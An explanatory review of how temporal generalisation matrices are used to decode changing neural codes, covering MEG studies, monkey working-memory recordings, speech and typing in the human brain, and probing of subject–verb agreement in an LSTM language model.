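Each MEG or EEG sensor picks up signals from many parts of the brain, so two sources can produce overlapping patterns even if they share no neurons. In King and colleagues' simulations, this overlap was random and averaged out across people. Real brains have similar layouts from person to person, so the overlap can go in the same direction in most people and remain after averaging.

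Sandhaeger and Siegel measured the problem by simulating MEG recordings with the head anatomy of 19 people. They placed two representations of realistic strength in separate sets of sources, 50 millimetres apart. With 1,000 trials per experiment, generalisation between the two was significant in 70% of the simulated experiments.

Mixing makes patterns more alike, so it cannot explain why a decoder fails to generalise. False generalisation in the simulations was usually much weaker than generalisation between identical representations. This supports reading King and colleagues' square as true generalisation, because its off-diagonal scores were close to those on the diagonal. But MEG cannot distinguish neurons that lie very close together, so a code that moved between neighbouring cells could still produce a square.

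King and colleagues interpret the diagonal band as a series of different brain areas becoming active. The band shows that the pattern changed, but two areas would be enough to produce such a band. Suppose area A fades in equal steps from full strength to nothing while area B grows by the same steps. The cosines at the four moments would equal those in the table above, without any jitter. Deciding between these accounts requires other evidence, such as recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

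### Training in one condition and testing in another

The training and test data can also come from different conditions. King and Dehaene propose this to find out which stages of processing two conditions share and whether their timing differs. The rows of the matrix then represent times in the first condition, and the columns represent times in the second.

If the same stages occur at the same times in both conditions, the band stays on the diagonal. If every stage occurs 50 milliseconds earlier in the second condition, a decoder trained at 300 milliseconds works best at 250, and the whole band moves to the earlier side of the diagonal. If only the later stages speed up, the band leaves the diagonal where the change begins. If the second condition lacks a stage, the decoders for that stage don't work at any test time. Comparing the conditions only at matching times could miss a shared stage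 if its timing differs.

*Evidence for a general performance‐monitoring system in the human brain* provides an example with 13 people. Decoders that distinguished errors from correct movements 8 to 112 milliseconds after the movement also distinguished unexpected from expected feedback 304 to 376 milliseconds after the feedback appeared. The best average AUC was only 0.56. The same decoders did not generalise significantly to the difference between positive and negative feedback, which suggests that the shared activity was related more to surprise than to whether the feedback was positive or negative.

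Timing can also change when two tasks compete. *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* (2015) reports that the brain could process two tasks in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. After about 500 milliseconds, the processes for the first task became shorter, while those for the second became longer or started later.

In *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection*, Yang, Xiang and Huang (2026) tested the working-memory theory of the P300 by checking whether decoders generalised between two tasks. In one task, 26 people looked for rare targets among common items. In the other, the n-back, a standard test of working memory, they judged whether each item matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Decoders trained on EEG from either task worked on the other, mainly at the times associated with the P300.

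The high scores lay mostly off the diagonal, at later times in the n-back task. In one comparison, which used electrodes over the back of the head and three-step matches, the best scores came from pairing activity at about 480 milliseconds in the rare-target task with activity at about 590 milliseconds in the n-back task.

Yang and colleagues take the shared pattern as support for the theory that the P300 reflects an update of working memory. But both tasks also require people to recognise an important item, so the pattern could reflect that instead. They also describe Rolf Verleger's objection to the theory, which is that an adequate model of the environment should already allow for rare items, so it is unclear why a rare item should require more updating than a common one.

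Their matrix for the rare-target task alone was mostly diagonal, with broader generalisation between about 350 and 700 milliseconds, whereas King and colleagues found a square pattern. One possible reason is that a rare target usually also differs from the items just before it, so this kind of task combines the local and global novelty that King and colleagues had separated.

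## Working memory in monkeys: how a memory can last while its code changes

In the monkey prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, decoders trained on activity soon after a cue often fail within a second, even in trials where the monkey goes on to respond correctly. Neuroscientists had long expected working memory to keep information there in one lasting pattern of activity, because some prefrontal neurons keep firing while a monkey waits to use what it has seen. If it did, the matrix should contain a square.

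These results come from electrodes that record single neurons, so they avoid the mixing of sources in MEG and EEG. But each session usually yields only a few neurons, so researchers combine neurons from many sessions as if they had recorded them all together. This discards any noise that neurons share within a trial and blurs changes whose timing varies from trial to trial.

### Decoders that stop working

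In the cat-and-dog task that Meyers and colleagues analysed, monkeys saw a cat, a dog or a blend of the two for 600 milliseconds, waited one second, and then released a lever if the next picture belonged to the same category. Each decoder used a random 256 of the 525 recorded prefrontal neurons. To stop the decoders from relying on visual resemblance, the researchers trained them on pictures made from two of the three original cats and two of the three original dogs, and tested them on pictures made from the third cat and third dog. The decoders showed little transfer between periods of the trial, which produced the diagonal matrix described earlier.

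Meyers and colleagues tested whether the same neurons carried the category throughout while their responses weakened. They removed the 64 neurons that were most informative at one time, then trained and tested new decoders on the other 192 at every time. Accuracy fell at the time used to choose the neurons and barely changed at other times, so the most informative neurons were different at different times. A weaker signal spread over many neurons could still have lasted, but it would have been hard to detect because accuracy in the middle of the delay was only 67% (chance was 50%), even without the restriction on pictures.

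Stokes and colleagues found that the matrix changed shape during the trial. Monkeys learned to pair three cues with three target pictures. After a half-second cue, pictures appeared one at a time, with gaps of 400 to 800 milliseconds, until the paired target appeared and the monkey responded with an eye movement. In recordings from 627 prefrontal neurons, decoders trained earliest in the trial soon failed, but those trained 400 to 450 milliseconds after cue onset kept working into the delay, so the narrow diagonal widened into a block. No decoder trained during the cue or the delay could identify the target when it appeared, so the delay activity was neither a prolonged response to the cue nor an advance copy of the target's pattern.

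In both tasks, the monkeys had to turn the first picture into a category or an associated picture, which could explain why the code changed. Spaak and colleagues therefore analysed a simpler task, in which monkeys remembered where a spot had appeared and later looked there. They analysed 698 neurons from a first experiment with four locations and a fixed three-second delay, and 139 neurons from a second with eight locations and unpredictable delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

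They used correlations rather than a trained classifier. For each neuron, they took the difference in firing rate between two locations, then correlated these differences across neurons between two halves of the trials. A positive correlation between two times means that the same pattern distinguishes the locations at both. The code generalised significantly over time in both experiments, but it also changed significantly during the cue and the early delay. It then stabilised about one second after the cue appeared in the first experiment and 0.8 seconds after it in the second. In the first experiment, it changed again around the eye movement.

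Part of the change came from neurons becoming informative one after another, in an order that was similar in both halves of the data. Other neurons changed which location they preferred. In the first experiment, 83 of 324 location-selective neurons changed preference at some point in the trial, but only 10 of 189 did so within the delay, about as many as expected by chance. When Spaak and colleagues simulated neurons with fixed preferences, the code still changed over time, though less.

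The relations between the locations hardly changed. Spaak and colleagues measured the distance between the activity for each pair of locations, and these distances correlated at 0.91 between the cue and the delay. A fixed decoder may still fail, though, because the points can rotate without changing the distances between them.

### A fixed component among moving ones

A memory can last in one part of the activity while other parts change. Suppose a monkey remembers whether a spot was on the left or the right, and that only three directions in its neural activity matter. As in the earlier model, the activity for "right" scatters around +aₜ and the activity for "left" around −aₜ. At four moments in the delay, the effect of the label is:

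- a₁ = (1, 2, 0)
- a₂ = (1, 0, 2)
- a₃ = (1, −2, 0)
- a₄ = (1, 0, −2)

The first number never changes. The other two describe a stronger component that makes a quarter turn between moments. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

The best decoder for moment 1 has weights proportional to (1, 2, 0), a vector of length √5. At moment 2, the label's effect along that direction is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 2)/√5 = 0.45, so the accuracy is Φ(0.45), or 0.67. At moment 3, the effect is (1 − 4)/√5 = −1.34, and accuracy drops to 0.09. For a decoder that uses only the first number, the effect is 1 at every moment, so the accuracy stays at 0.84.

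| Decoder | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at moment 1 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| New decoder at each moment | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reads only the fixed component | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A decoder trained at a single moment relies on whatever separates the labels best at that moment, which here is mostly the component that changes over time. It can therefore fail at other times, or score below chance, even if another component never changes.

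In *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016) looked for a fixed component in recordings from two tasks. Monkeys remembered one of eight locations in one task (645 neurons) and the frequency of a vibration on the finger in the other (479 neurons). Both tasks had a half-second cue and a three-second delay.

For each location or frequency, they averaged every neuron's activity over the whole delay. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. They kept two directions for location and one for frequency, and each set of directions defines a subspace. In the worked example, averaging the four vectors gives (1, 0, 0), because the parts that change over time cancel out.

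During most of the delay, decoding from this fixed subspace was about as accurate as decoding from one refitted every quarter of a second. The refitted subspace gave better accuracy during the cue and early in the delay. But when Murray and colleagues applied a subspace fitted at one moment to activity more than half a second away, decoding was less accurate than with the fixed subspace.

Overall activity nevertheless changed so much that the population's state at the end of the delay was no more similar to its state early in the delay than to its state before the cue. Much of this change must have been similar for all the remembered items, or have been in directions that carried little information about them. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a change in the average activity mₜ rather than in the label's effect aₜ.

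### One decoder for all times

To test for a common code directly, researchers can train one decoder on activity from all times and score it separately at each time on held-out trials. If it scores well at every time, one set of weights is enough to read the information, regardless of the off-diagonal scores. In the worked example, this decoder uses the fixed component and scores 0.84 throughout.

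If the code reverses completely between two moments, no linear decoder can work at both, because weights that give the right answer for aₜ give the wrong one for −aₜ. This may matter for the prefrontal cortex, where Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues report in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* that the population reached a stable state during the delay, but with its tuning reversed relative to the cue period. One decoder could then work throughout the delay without working during the cue.

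A good score from a common decoder doesn't prove that any component lasted, either. In the four-unit chain from the start of this account, a different unit carries the information at each moment. A decoder that weights all four units equally still works at every moment, because it always includes the active one. If each unit's signal is √5 times the noise, as strong as the whole code in the worked example, this decoder scores 0.87, slightly better than the decoder for the fixed component.

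The two cases come apart when the researcher leaves some moments out of training:

| Code and training moments | Score at moments 1 and 3 | Score at moments 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed component, trained on all four | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fixed component, trained on 1 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chain, trained on all four | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chain, trained on 1 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The common decoder also does worse when the chain is longer. With a hundred units instead of four, its equal weights would add the noise of 99 silent units to the signal from one, and it would score only 0.59.

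Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, applied this logic to a task with a distractor. Monkeys saw a target for 300 milliseconds, waited a second, saw a distractor at a different location, waited another second, and then looked at the target's location. Decoders trained on the activity of 256 prefrontal neurons during one delay worked well within that delay but significantly worse in the other.

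The researchers then searched for a subspace in which the activity for each location was the same in both delays, penalising any loss of information about the location. They fitted it to the last half-second of each delay. Decoding accuracy in this subspace was 68% in the first delay and 70% in the second, almost the same as with all the activity (chance was 14%, as there were seven locations). Decoders trained on one delay and tested on the other no longer did significantly worse than decoders trained and tested on the same delay, though one of the two comparisons came close to significance (p ≈ 0.08).

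A flexible search might find a common subspace for any two sets of patterns, so Parthasarathy and colleagues repeated their search after pairing each location's activity in the first delay with a different location's activity in the second. This time they found no subspace that was both stable and informative. The original subspace also worked during the distractor and the first half of the second delay, which they had not used to fit it. It did not work during the target or the first half of the first delay, so the common code seems to have begun about 800 milliseconds after the target appeared, close to when Spaak and colleagues' plateaus began.

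The result depended on the method used to find the subspace. When Parthasarathy and colleagues used Murray and colleagues' method, the code in the subspace was stable before the distractor but changed afterwards. A subspace from linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, allowed decoding across both delays, but the activity for each location still moved within it. That movement was too small to make the decoder confuse seven widely spaced locations, but it could matter if the monkey had to remember finer differences.

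### Is the changing activity the memory?

Meyers and colleagues describe the memory as a sequence in which one small group of neurons continually passes information to another. They speculate that this could protect memories of earlier pictures from interference by new ones and help an animal keep track of when things happened.

Murray and colleagues object that a memory held in a purely changing code would be hard to use. The neurons that receive it would need different weights at each moment, and so would need a signal of how much time had passed. If the delay always has the same length, weights suited to its last moment would be enough. Both of their tasks had fixed delays, so a purely changing code could have worked, but they still found a stable one. Spaak and colleagues' second experiment, where the monkeys could not predict when the delay would end, also produced a plateau.

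Murray and colleagues also compared the recordings with four simulated circuits. A network that settled into one lasting pattern had a stable code but lacked the strong changes in overall activity. A chain of neurons and a chaotic network had the changes but no stable code in the fixed subspace. The fourth network, which kept the memory in a stable subspace while other activity varied, reproduced both features. Because they designed it to do so, the match shows that the combination is possible but is not independent evidence for the mechanism. They add that methods that search explicitly for stability over time can find a stable subspace even in the chain and the chaotic network.

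Stokes and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which the cue briefly changes the strength of connections between neurons. The changed connections could hold the memory with little or no lasting activity, and the weak code in the delay would come from background firing passing through them. Their main evidence is that a neutral picture that was never a target produced different patterns of activity depending on the earlier cue. The cue could be decoded more reliably from these patterns than from activity in the delay. But activity already differed slightly between cues before the picture appeared, and this difference could also have changed the response. Spaak and colleagues likewise say they can't tell from their results whether the memory depends on lasting activity or changed connections.

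The early changes may also be a good way to create a stable memory. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* uses mathematical analysis and trained neural networks to argue that changing codes arise when a network loads information efficiently, and reports that monkey recordings confirm a key prediction. A seminar abstract on the theory, World Wide's *Dynamic Coding*, explains that the best inputs are largely orthogonal (at right angles) to the activity that later persists.

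A network with two patterns of activity shows how this could help. The first pattern keeps whatever strength it has. At each step, the second adds its current strength to the first and then halves. An input of 1 to the lasting pattern leaves a memory of strength 1. The same input to the fading pattern builds up a memory of strength 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, in the lasting pattern. A decoder trained at the start would learn the fading pattern and fail later, even though the lasting memory is twice as strong as direct input would have made it.

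None of these recordings shows which part of the activity the monkey uses. Parthasarathy and colleagues found less information in the stable subspace when the monkeys made errors, but the decrease was not significantly larger there than outside it. The brain might also read the memory from another area. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, which describes a similar task, reports that the distractor changed the code in the lateral prefrontal cortex but not in the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements. To find out whether the monkey uses the stable subspace, researchers would need to change the activity in that subspace alone and check whether the monkey then looked at the wrong place.

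### Memory codes in people

Recordings from people also show codes that change early and settle later. In *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, decoders trained on voltage recordings gave a mostly diagonal matrix when the delay was short. When the delay was long, the matrix began the same way, but decoders generalised broadly from about halfway through. An experiment with only short delays could therefore have missed the stable code.

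How stable the code is also depends on the brain region. Oh and colleagues found stable codes for remembered tilts at electrodes over the front and centre of the head. At electrodes towards the back, the code changed over time in one task and had both stable and changing parts in another. Scalp electrodes locate activity only roughly, so this doesn't show that the stable code was in the prefrontal cortex.

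*Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* reports both stable and changing codes in the visual cortex. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, while people remembered the tilt of a pattern for 13 seconds. Decoders generalised widely across time, but the code changed somewhat near the beginning and end of the delay. The researchers also found the two directions that best separated the tilts at each time, and measured the angles between the planes these directions defined. The planes from early and late in the delay differed most often from those at other times. Because the fMRI signal lags several seconds behind neural activity, some of the early change could reflect the shift from seeing the pattern to remembering it.

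## Speech and typing in the human brain: several items held at once

A listener hears speech sounds in quick succession, whereas a monkey in a memory task has one item to remember and a quiet delay in which to do it. A single speech sound often lasts less than a tenth of a second, but the brain's response to it lasts several times as long, so each new sound arrives while the brain is still processing earlier ones. If the brain used the same pattern of activity for all these sounds, they would mix, and the listener could not tell "pets" from "pest", which contain the same sounds in a different order.

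In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) used temporal generalisation matrices to find out how the brain keeps successive sounds apart.

### Three speech sounds at once

Twenty-one native English speakers listened to an hour of stories read by computer voices while MEG recorded their brain activity. Each person heard the stories twice, which gave responses to 50,518 speech sounds. The labels were 14 phonetic features, which describe how a speaker makes a sound. One is whether the vocal cords vibrate, which separates "b" from "p". Another is whether the sound is a plosive, such as "t", which the speaker makes by briefly blocking the air.

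The researchers first removed the part of the MEG signal that they could predict from the loudness and pitch of the speech. They then trained linear decoders on a random half of the sounds. For the other half, they tried to predict each decoder's output from the true values of 31 features, including the sound's position in the word and how predictable it was. The score was the weight on the feature the decoder was meant to detect. If a decoder for vibrating vocal cords worked only because such sounds often began words, the weight would go to word position instead.

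The effects were very small. Accuracy, measured in the ordinary way, was 51–52%, where chance was 50%, but the difference was reliable because there were so many sounds.

Phonetic features were decodable for about 300 milliseconds, while the average speech sound lasted 78 milliseconds. A decoder trained at one moment worked for only about 80 milliseconds, so the matrix had a narrow diagonal band. Separate decoders could recover the features of about three successive sounds from the activity at a single moment.

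Decoders trained on the first sounds of words also worked on second, third and last sounds, so at least part of the code is common to all positions. They worked much better on other first sounds, though. Another part of the code may depend on position, which could help keep the sounds of a word apart, or first sounds may just resemble each other in other ways.

The code changed faster or slower depending on the speech. Decoders generalised 56 milliseconds longer for the longest quarter of the sounds (averaging 135 milliseconds) than for the shortest quarter (averaging 45 milliseconds). Predictable sounds became decodable earlier than surprising ones. Sounds also stayed decodable longer when many words still matched what the listener had heard.

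### How a moving code carries order

A simplified example shows how a code that changes can keep sounds in order. Suppose that a new sound arrives every 80 milliseconds, and that the response to each sound passes through three patterns, c₁, c₂ and c₃, spending 80 milliseconds in each. The label is +1 for a plosive and −1 for any other sound. Just after the last sound of a word arrives, the activity is

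x = y₀c₁ + y₁c₂ + y₂c₃,

where y₀ is the label of the current sound, y₁ that of the previous sound, and y₂ that of the one before.

If the three patterns are at right angles, a decoder for c₁ is unaffected by the other two. It was trained on activity from the first 80 milliseconds after a sound began, so it always gives the label of the current sound. A decoder trained on activity from 80 to 160 milliseconds learned c₂, so at the same moment it gives the label of the previous sound.

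| Word | Decoder for c₁ | Decoder for c₂ | Decoder for c₃ | Total in a stable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pest" | +1 ("t") | −1 ("s") | −1 ("e") | −1 |
| "pets" | −1 ("s") | +1 ("t") | −1 ("e") | −1 |

In a stable code, all three labels would share one pattern, and only their total would remain. Both words have the same total, so the order of the last two sounds would be lost.

Murray and colleagues object that neurons reading a purely changing code would need information about the time. This matters less for speech, because a group of neurons tuned to c₂ would always receive the previous sound, and three such groups would be enough to follow the last three sounds.

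Gwilliams and colleagues lined up the matrices for neighbouring positions in a word to check how well the real patterns separated successive sounds. On average, only 7.3% of the significant cells overlapped, though the signals were so weak that some overlap could have gone undetected.

They also trained a regression to estimate from the activity how long ago a sound had begun. Between 100 and 400 milliseconds, its estimates correlated with the true times at 0.87. This doesn't show that the code for a phonetic feature contains the time, because in the earlier model the regression could succeed even if the label's effect aₜ never changed. It could estimate the time from the average response mₜ, which is common to all sounds. The narrow band in the matrix is better evidence because it concerns the label's effect.

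### From sounds to sentences

A listener also has to hold words and phrases, which last longer than single sounds. In *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) analysed largely the same recordings again, using 54 features at six levels, from phonetic features to meaning. They aligned the data to the end of each word. "Lexical–syntactic" features include whether a word is a noun, "syntactic operations" include how many phrases open or close at a word, and "syntactic state" describes where the word stands in the structure of the sentence.

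| Level | Decodable for | One decoder works for |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | 184 ms | 64 ms |
| Word form | 752 ms | 384 ms |
| Lexical–syntactic | 536 ms | 224 ms |
| Syntactic operation | 1,392 ms | 720 ms |
| Syntactic state | 1,250 ms | 1,600 ms |

The sixth level, meaning, was decodable throughout the recording window. Higher-level features generally lasted longer and their neural code changed more slowly, although word form outlasted the lexical–syntactic features above it.

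The figures for syntactic state are unreliable because neighbouring words often have similar places in the sentence structure, so a decoder can still be right long after the response to one word has ended. When the researchers simulated a brief response to syntactic state, the feature stayed decodable for much longer than the response lasted. They found no such problem at the other levels.

Their simulations also tested whether a moving code prevents interference. They gave successive words labels that alternated between +1 and −1, and simulated a response with one fixed pattern that lasted about as long as a word. At the pace of the stories, neighbouring responses cancelled out and the labels could not be recovered. The labels could be recovered if two seconds of silence separated the words, or at the stories' pace if the response moved between sensors.

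### Typing and attempted speech

People producing language also have to prepare the next items while carrying out the current one. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) studied 35 skilled typists with MEG or EEG. The typists read a Spanish sentence of five to eight words, waited 1.5 seconds, and typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. The researchers decoded letters, syllables, words and "contexts", meaning the vectors that the language model GPT-2 produced from the sentence up to each word.

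Zhang and colleagues could decode letters from the MEG data for 1.1 seconds, although a key press lasted only about 0.1 seconds. They could decode up to five successive letters from the activity at a single moment. When they tested each decoder on the neighbouring letters as well as the current one, the matrices showed parallel diagonal bands, one for each letter, as expected from a moving code.

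Syllables were decodable for 1.4 seconds, words for 2.8 and contexts for 3. Before a word, contexts became decodable first, followed by words, syllables and letters. Decoders trained at the start of an item also worked for longer at higher levels, from 280 milliseconds for letters to 780 for contexts. Contexts lasted longer partly because of how they were labelled, since GPT-2 computes its vectors for successive words from mostly the same text.

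MEG could not show whether these codes moved between brain areas or changed within one. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined brain activity at a much finer spatial scale, using recordings from two people whose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had left them unable to speak intelligibly. Each had four implanted arrays of 64 electrodes, and each array covered a patch of cortex 3.2 millimetres wide. Between them, they attempted to say about 20,000 sentences.

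All eight arrays gave diagonal matrices, so the code can change within a small patch of cortex. The Transmitter's *Shifting neural code powers speech comprehension* describes a related result in listeners, in whom a word's sounds, stress and identity became available one after another within one auditory area.

The studies of listening, typing and attempted speech agree that the code changes while the information stays decodable, and that it generally changes more slowly for larger units. They differ widely in how long one pattern lasts:

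| Item | Average length | One decoder works for |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sound, heard | 78 ms | about 80 ms |
| Letter, typed | 103 ms | 280 ms |
| Syllable, typed | 297 ms | 320 ms |
| Word, typed | 799 ms | 360 ms |
| Speech sound, attempted | 326 ms | 1,030 ms |
| Syllable, attempted | 518 ms | 1,640 ms |
| Word, attempted | 618 ms | 2,450 ms |

The studies did not all measure these durations the same way, so only large differences matter. In attempted speech, a decoder worked for three to four times the length of an item. Neighbouring items must therefore have shared some of their patterns, and Gadonneix and colleagues' claim that the code avoids interference seems too strong. However, a decoder can still separate patterns that partly overlap, because they do not need to be at right angles.

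Timing errors may have exaggerated the overlap. Because the participants' speech was unintelligible, the researchers used a neural network to estimate from the brain recordings when each sound occurred. Errors in these estimates would vary from trial to trial and widen the diagonal band, like the jitter described earlier.

### When neighbouring items predict each other

The main objection to these studies is that language is predictable, so correlations between sounds can make the brain seem to hold several items when it holds only one. Suppose that the brain responds only to the current sound, that a decoder can tell whether this sound is a vowel with 90% accuracy, and that vowels and consonants alternate 80% of the time. A decoder trained to identify the next sound can learn to give the opposite of the current one. It will be right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, even though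 the brain does not represent the next sound. The same reasoning applies to the previous sound.

Most of the debate concerns words. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports that the vector for an upcoming word could predict brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. This analysis used an encoding model, which predicts activity from the label, the reverse of what a decoder does. Many researchers took the result as evidence that the brain predicts the next word.

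Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, applied the same analysis to audio recordings, which cannot predict anything. The vector for an upcoming word still predicted the audio that came before it. This happened in all three sets of material they tested, including the stories Gwilliams and colleagues had used.

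Two common corrections did not remove the effect: deleting repeated word pairs, such as "Sherlock Holmes", and subtracting from each word's vector everything a linear model could predict from the previous word's vector. After the subtraction, the vector still identified the word, so the model could relearn which sounds tended to come before it. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls this explanation the "mirage" pathway and recommends experiments that test causes directly.

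In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) used a temporal generalisation matrix to test the claim that the brain activates a word's representation before the word begins. If it does, a model trained on activity after the word begins should also work on activity before it. They used about ten hours of MEG from each of three people, and recordings from electrodes in or on the brains of nine others. The model trained at about 300 milliseconds after the word began, when encoding was strongest, worked for at most the last 400 milliseconds before the word. This small overlap disappeared when the researchers removed everything in the earlier activity that they could predict from the later activity, but most of the encoding before the word remained.

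This is good evidence against an early copy of the pattern that the word later produces, but weaker evidence against prediction in general. The code changed quickly after the word began, so the brain could have prepared the word in a different pattern that the model would not detect. Removing the activity shared between the two periods would also remove any advance copy.

Azizpour and colleagues then added the vectors of neighbouring words to their model. The previous word improved its predictions even after the current word had started, but the next word improved them only after that next word had begun. Correlations between neighbouring words run in both directions, so if they explained the benefit, the next word should also have helped before it began. The difference supports the idea that the brain keeps earlier words active, but not that it activates later words in advance.

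The early decoding in the 2025 speech study does not require prediction either. The researchers measured time from the end of each word, and the average word lasted 293 milliseconds, so features that became decodable 170 milliseconds before the end could have come from the part of the word the listener had already heard. Philip Resnik, a linguist quoted by The Transmitter, considers the early decoding consistent with higher levels making predictions about lower ones.

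For speech sounds, the objection weakens the evidence from how long decoding lasts more than the evidence that the code changes. When Gwilliams and colleagues ran their analysis on the audio, they could decode phonetic features from 0 to 280 milliseconds, almost as long as in the brain, so duration alone doesn't show that the brain retained the sounds. But the audio gave a square matrix, and 92.5% of the significant cells for neighbouring sounds overlapped. The brain data gave a narrow band, which must have come from something the brain did to the sounds. Researchers have since looked for the same change in an artificial network trained on speech.

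The simulations from 2025 support the same conclusion. Although they preserved the correlations of the real stories, they produced a diagonal band only when the response patterns moved, not when they stayed fixed.

Another weakness of the 2022 analysis is that it assigned individual sounds to the training and test halves at random. Each sound's data covered 800 milliseconds, so neighbouring sounds in different halves shared much of their recording. With tens of thousands of sounds and only 208 sensors, a decoder could not have memorised much, but even a small bias might matter when accuracy is 51%. The studies of typing and attempted speech avoided this problem by keeping all copies of a sentence in the same fold.

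That precaution does not remove the correlations, because the same letter sequences occur in many sentences. In Spanish, for example, "q" is almost always followed by "u". A typist who has memorised a sentence can prepare the next letters, but the correlations could still inflate the count of five letters held at once.

Schönmann and colleagues suggest two ways to meet the objection. Researchers could use the predictability of the stimulus as a benchmark and count only what the brain data add to it, or they could select trials in which neighbouring items do not predict each other. An experiment could also present sounds or letters in random order, so that one item gives no information about the next. If earlier items could still be decoded, the predictability of the stimulus could not explain it.

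## Subject–verb agreement in a recurrent language model

Some of the doubts about brain recordings don't apply to an artificial network, where researchers can read each unit's exact value and change it to see whether the output depends on it. Temporal generalisation matrices entered the study of language models through two papers on how one network keeps the subject's grammatical number until the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues computed the matrix in 2018, and their paper won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) review that workshop in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. A year after the first paper, Lakretz and colleagues found two units that are largely responsible for keeping the number until the verb.

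The network is the LSTM from the example about the boys and the car. It has two layers of 650 units and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, so it had no special training in agreement.

### The agreement task

In the agreement task, researchers check whether the network gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The hard sentences contain an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in grammatical number, such as "car" in "The boys near the car greet the guy". People also make more mistakes with attractors, as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* notes. For example, they sometimes continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is".

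Giulianelli and colleagues' test set had 41 sentences from real text and nine nonsense versions of each. The nonsense versions replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type, so the network couldn't use the meaning to choose the verb. The network chose the correct verb in 78.1% of the real sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

Researchers still use this kind of test. *Learning from Context* (2026) tested new language models on 800 templates such as "The key near the cabinets is still here", and checked whether changing only "key" to "keys" changed which verb the models preferred. One of its measures requires the model to be right with both subjects, so a model that always preferred plural verbs would score zero.

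### One decoder for each word

To build the matrix, Giulianelli and colleagues selected Wikipedia sentences with the subject at step 0, the attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6, such as "The boys near the car almost always greet the guy". They trained a separate decoder at each step to predict the verb's number from the second layer's memory cells. They tested every decoder at every step, once on sentences where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and once on sentences where it did the reverse. Their matrices have training times along the columns, the opposite of King and Dehaene's convention.

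In the sentences the network got right, accuracy on the diagonal was high, with only a slight dip at the attractor. Decoders trained at steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well across those steps, while decoders trained at the subject and the verb worked poorly at other steps. The decoder trained at step 4 had the highest average score across all steps. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network represents number in at least two ways, with a short-lived "surface" form around the subject and a "deep" form that lasts until the verb.

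The decoders trained at the subject and the verb may have transferred poorly because they could rely on information about the current word. Just after the network reads "boys", its state contains a lot of information about that word. Alishahi and colleagues describe a study in which decoders could identify parts of speech quite accurately even from an LSTM with random weights, apparently because the states still reflected which words were nearby. A decoder at step 0 can therefore succeed by recognising plural nouns, and one at step 6 by recognising plural verbs. At step 4, the current word doesn't indicate the subject's number, so the decoder has to use information the network has kept from earlier words.

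The scoring method may also have made the transfer look worse than it was. Giulianelli and colleagues measured accuracy, which falls when the average activity shifts from one word to the next. Lakretz and colleagues used AUC, which is not affected by such shifts. In their simpler sentences, a decoder trained at the subject had a fairly high AUC at the second "the", just before the attractor. The surface form may therefore last longer than the 2018 matrix suggests.

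The noun at step 3 always had the opposite grammatical number to the subject, so a decoder trained there could have relied on decoding the latest noun's number and reversing it. The off-diagonal cells make this unlikely. At steps 1 and 2, the subject is the only noun so far, so such a decoder would be wrong, but the decoders trained at steps 3 to 5 worked at those steps.

### From one component to another

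Researchers can use the same procedure to compare parts of a network at a single time step. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, three gates, and an output, so a two-layer network has ten sets of values at each word. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a decoder on each set at step 4 and tested it on all ten.

Hupkes (2020), who co-wrote both papers, gives the main scores in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*. For sentences the network got right, the second layer's outputs and memory cells carried the number best:

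| Decoder trained on | Tested on outputs | Tested on memory cells |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, second layer | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Memory cells, second layer | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The good transfer is unsurprising, because an LSTM computes each unit's output from its memory cell:

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

Here cₜ is the value in the cell, hₜ is the output, and oₜ is the output gate, which lies between 0 and 1. Tanh maps any value to between −1 and 1 without changing its sign. A unit's output therefore has the same sign as its cell value, although the gate can make it much smaller.

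The first layer did worse. For sentences the network got wrong, no component in either layer consistently represented the subject's number.

### Sentences the network gets wrong

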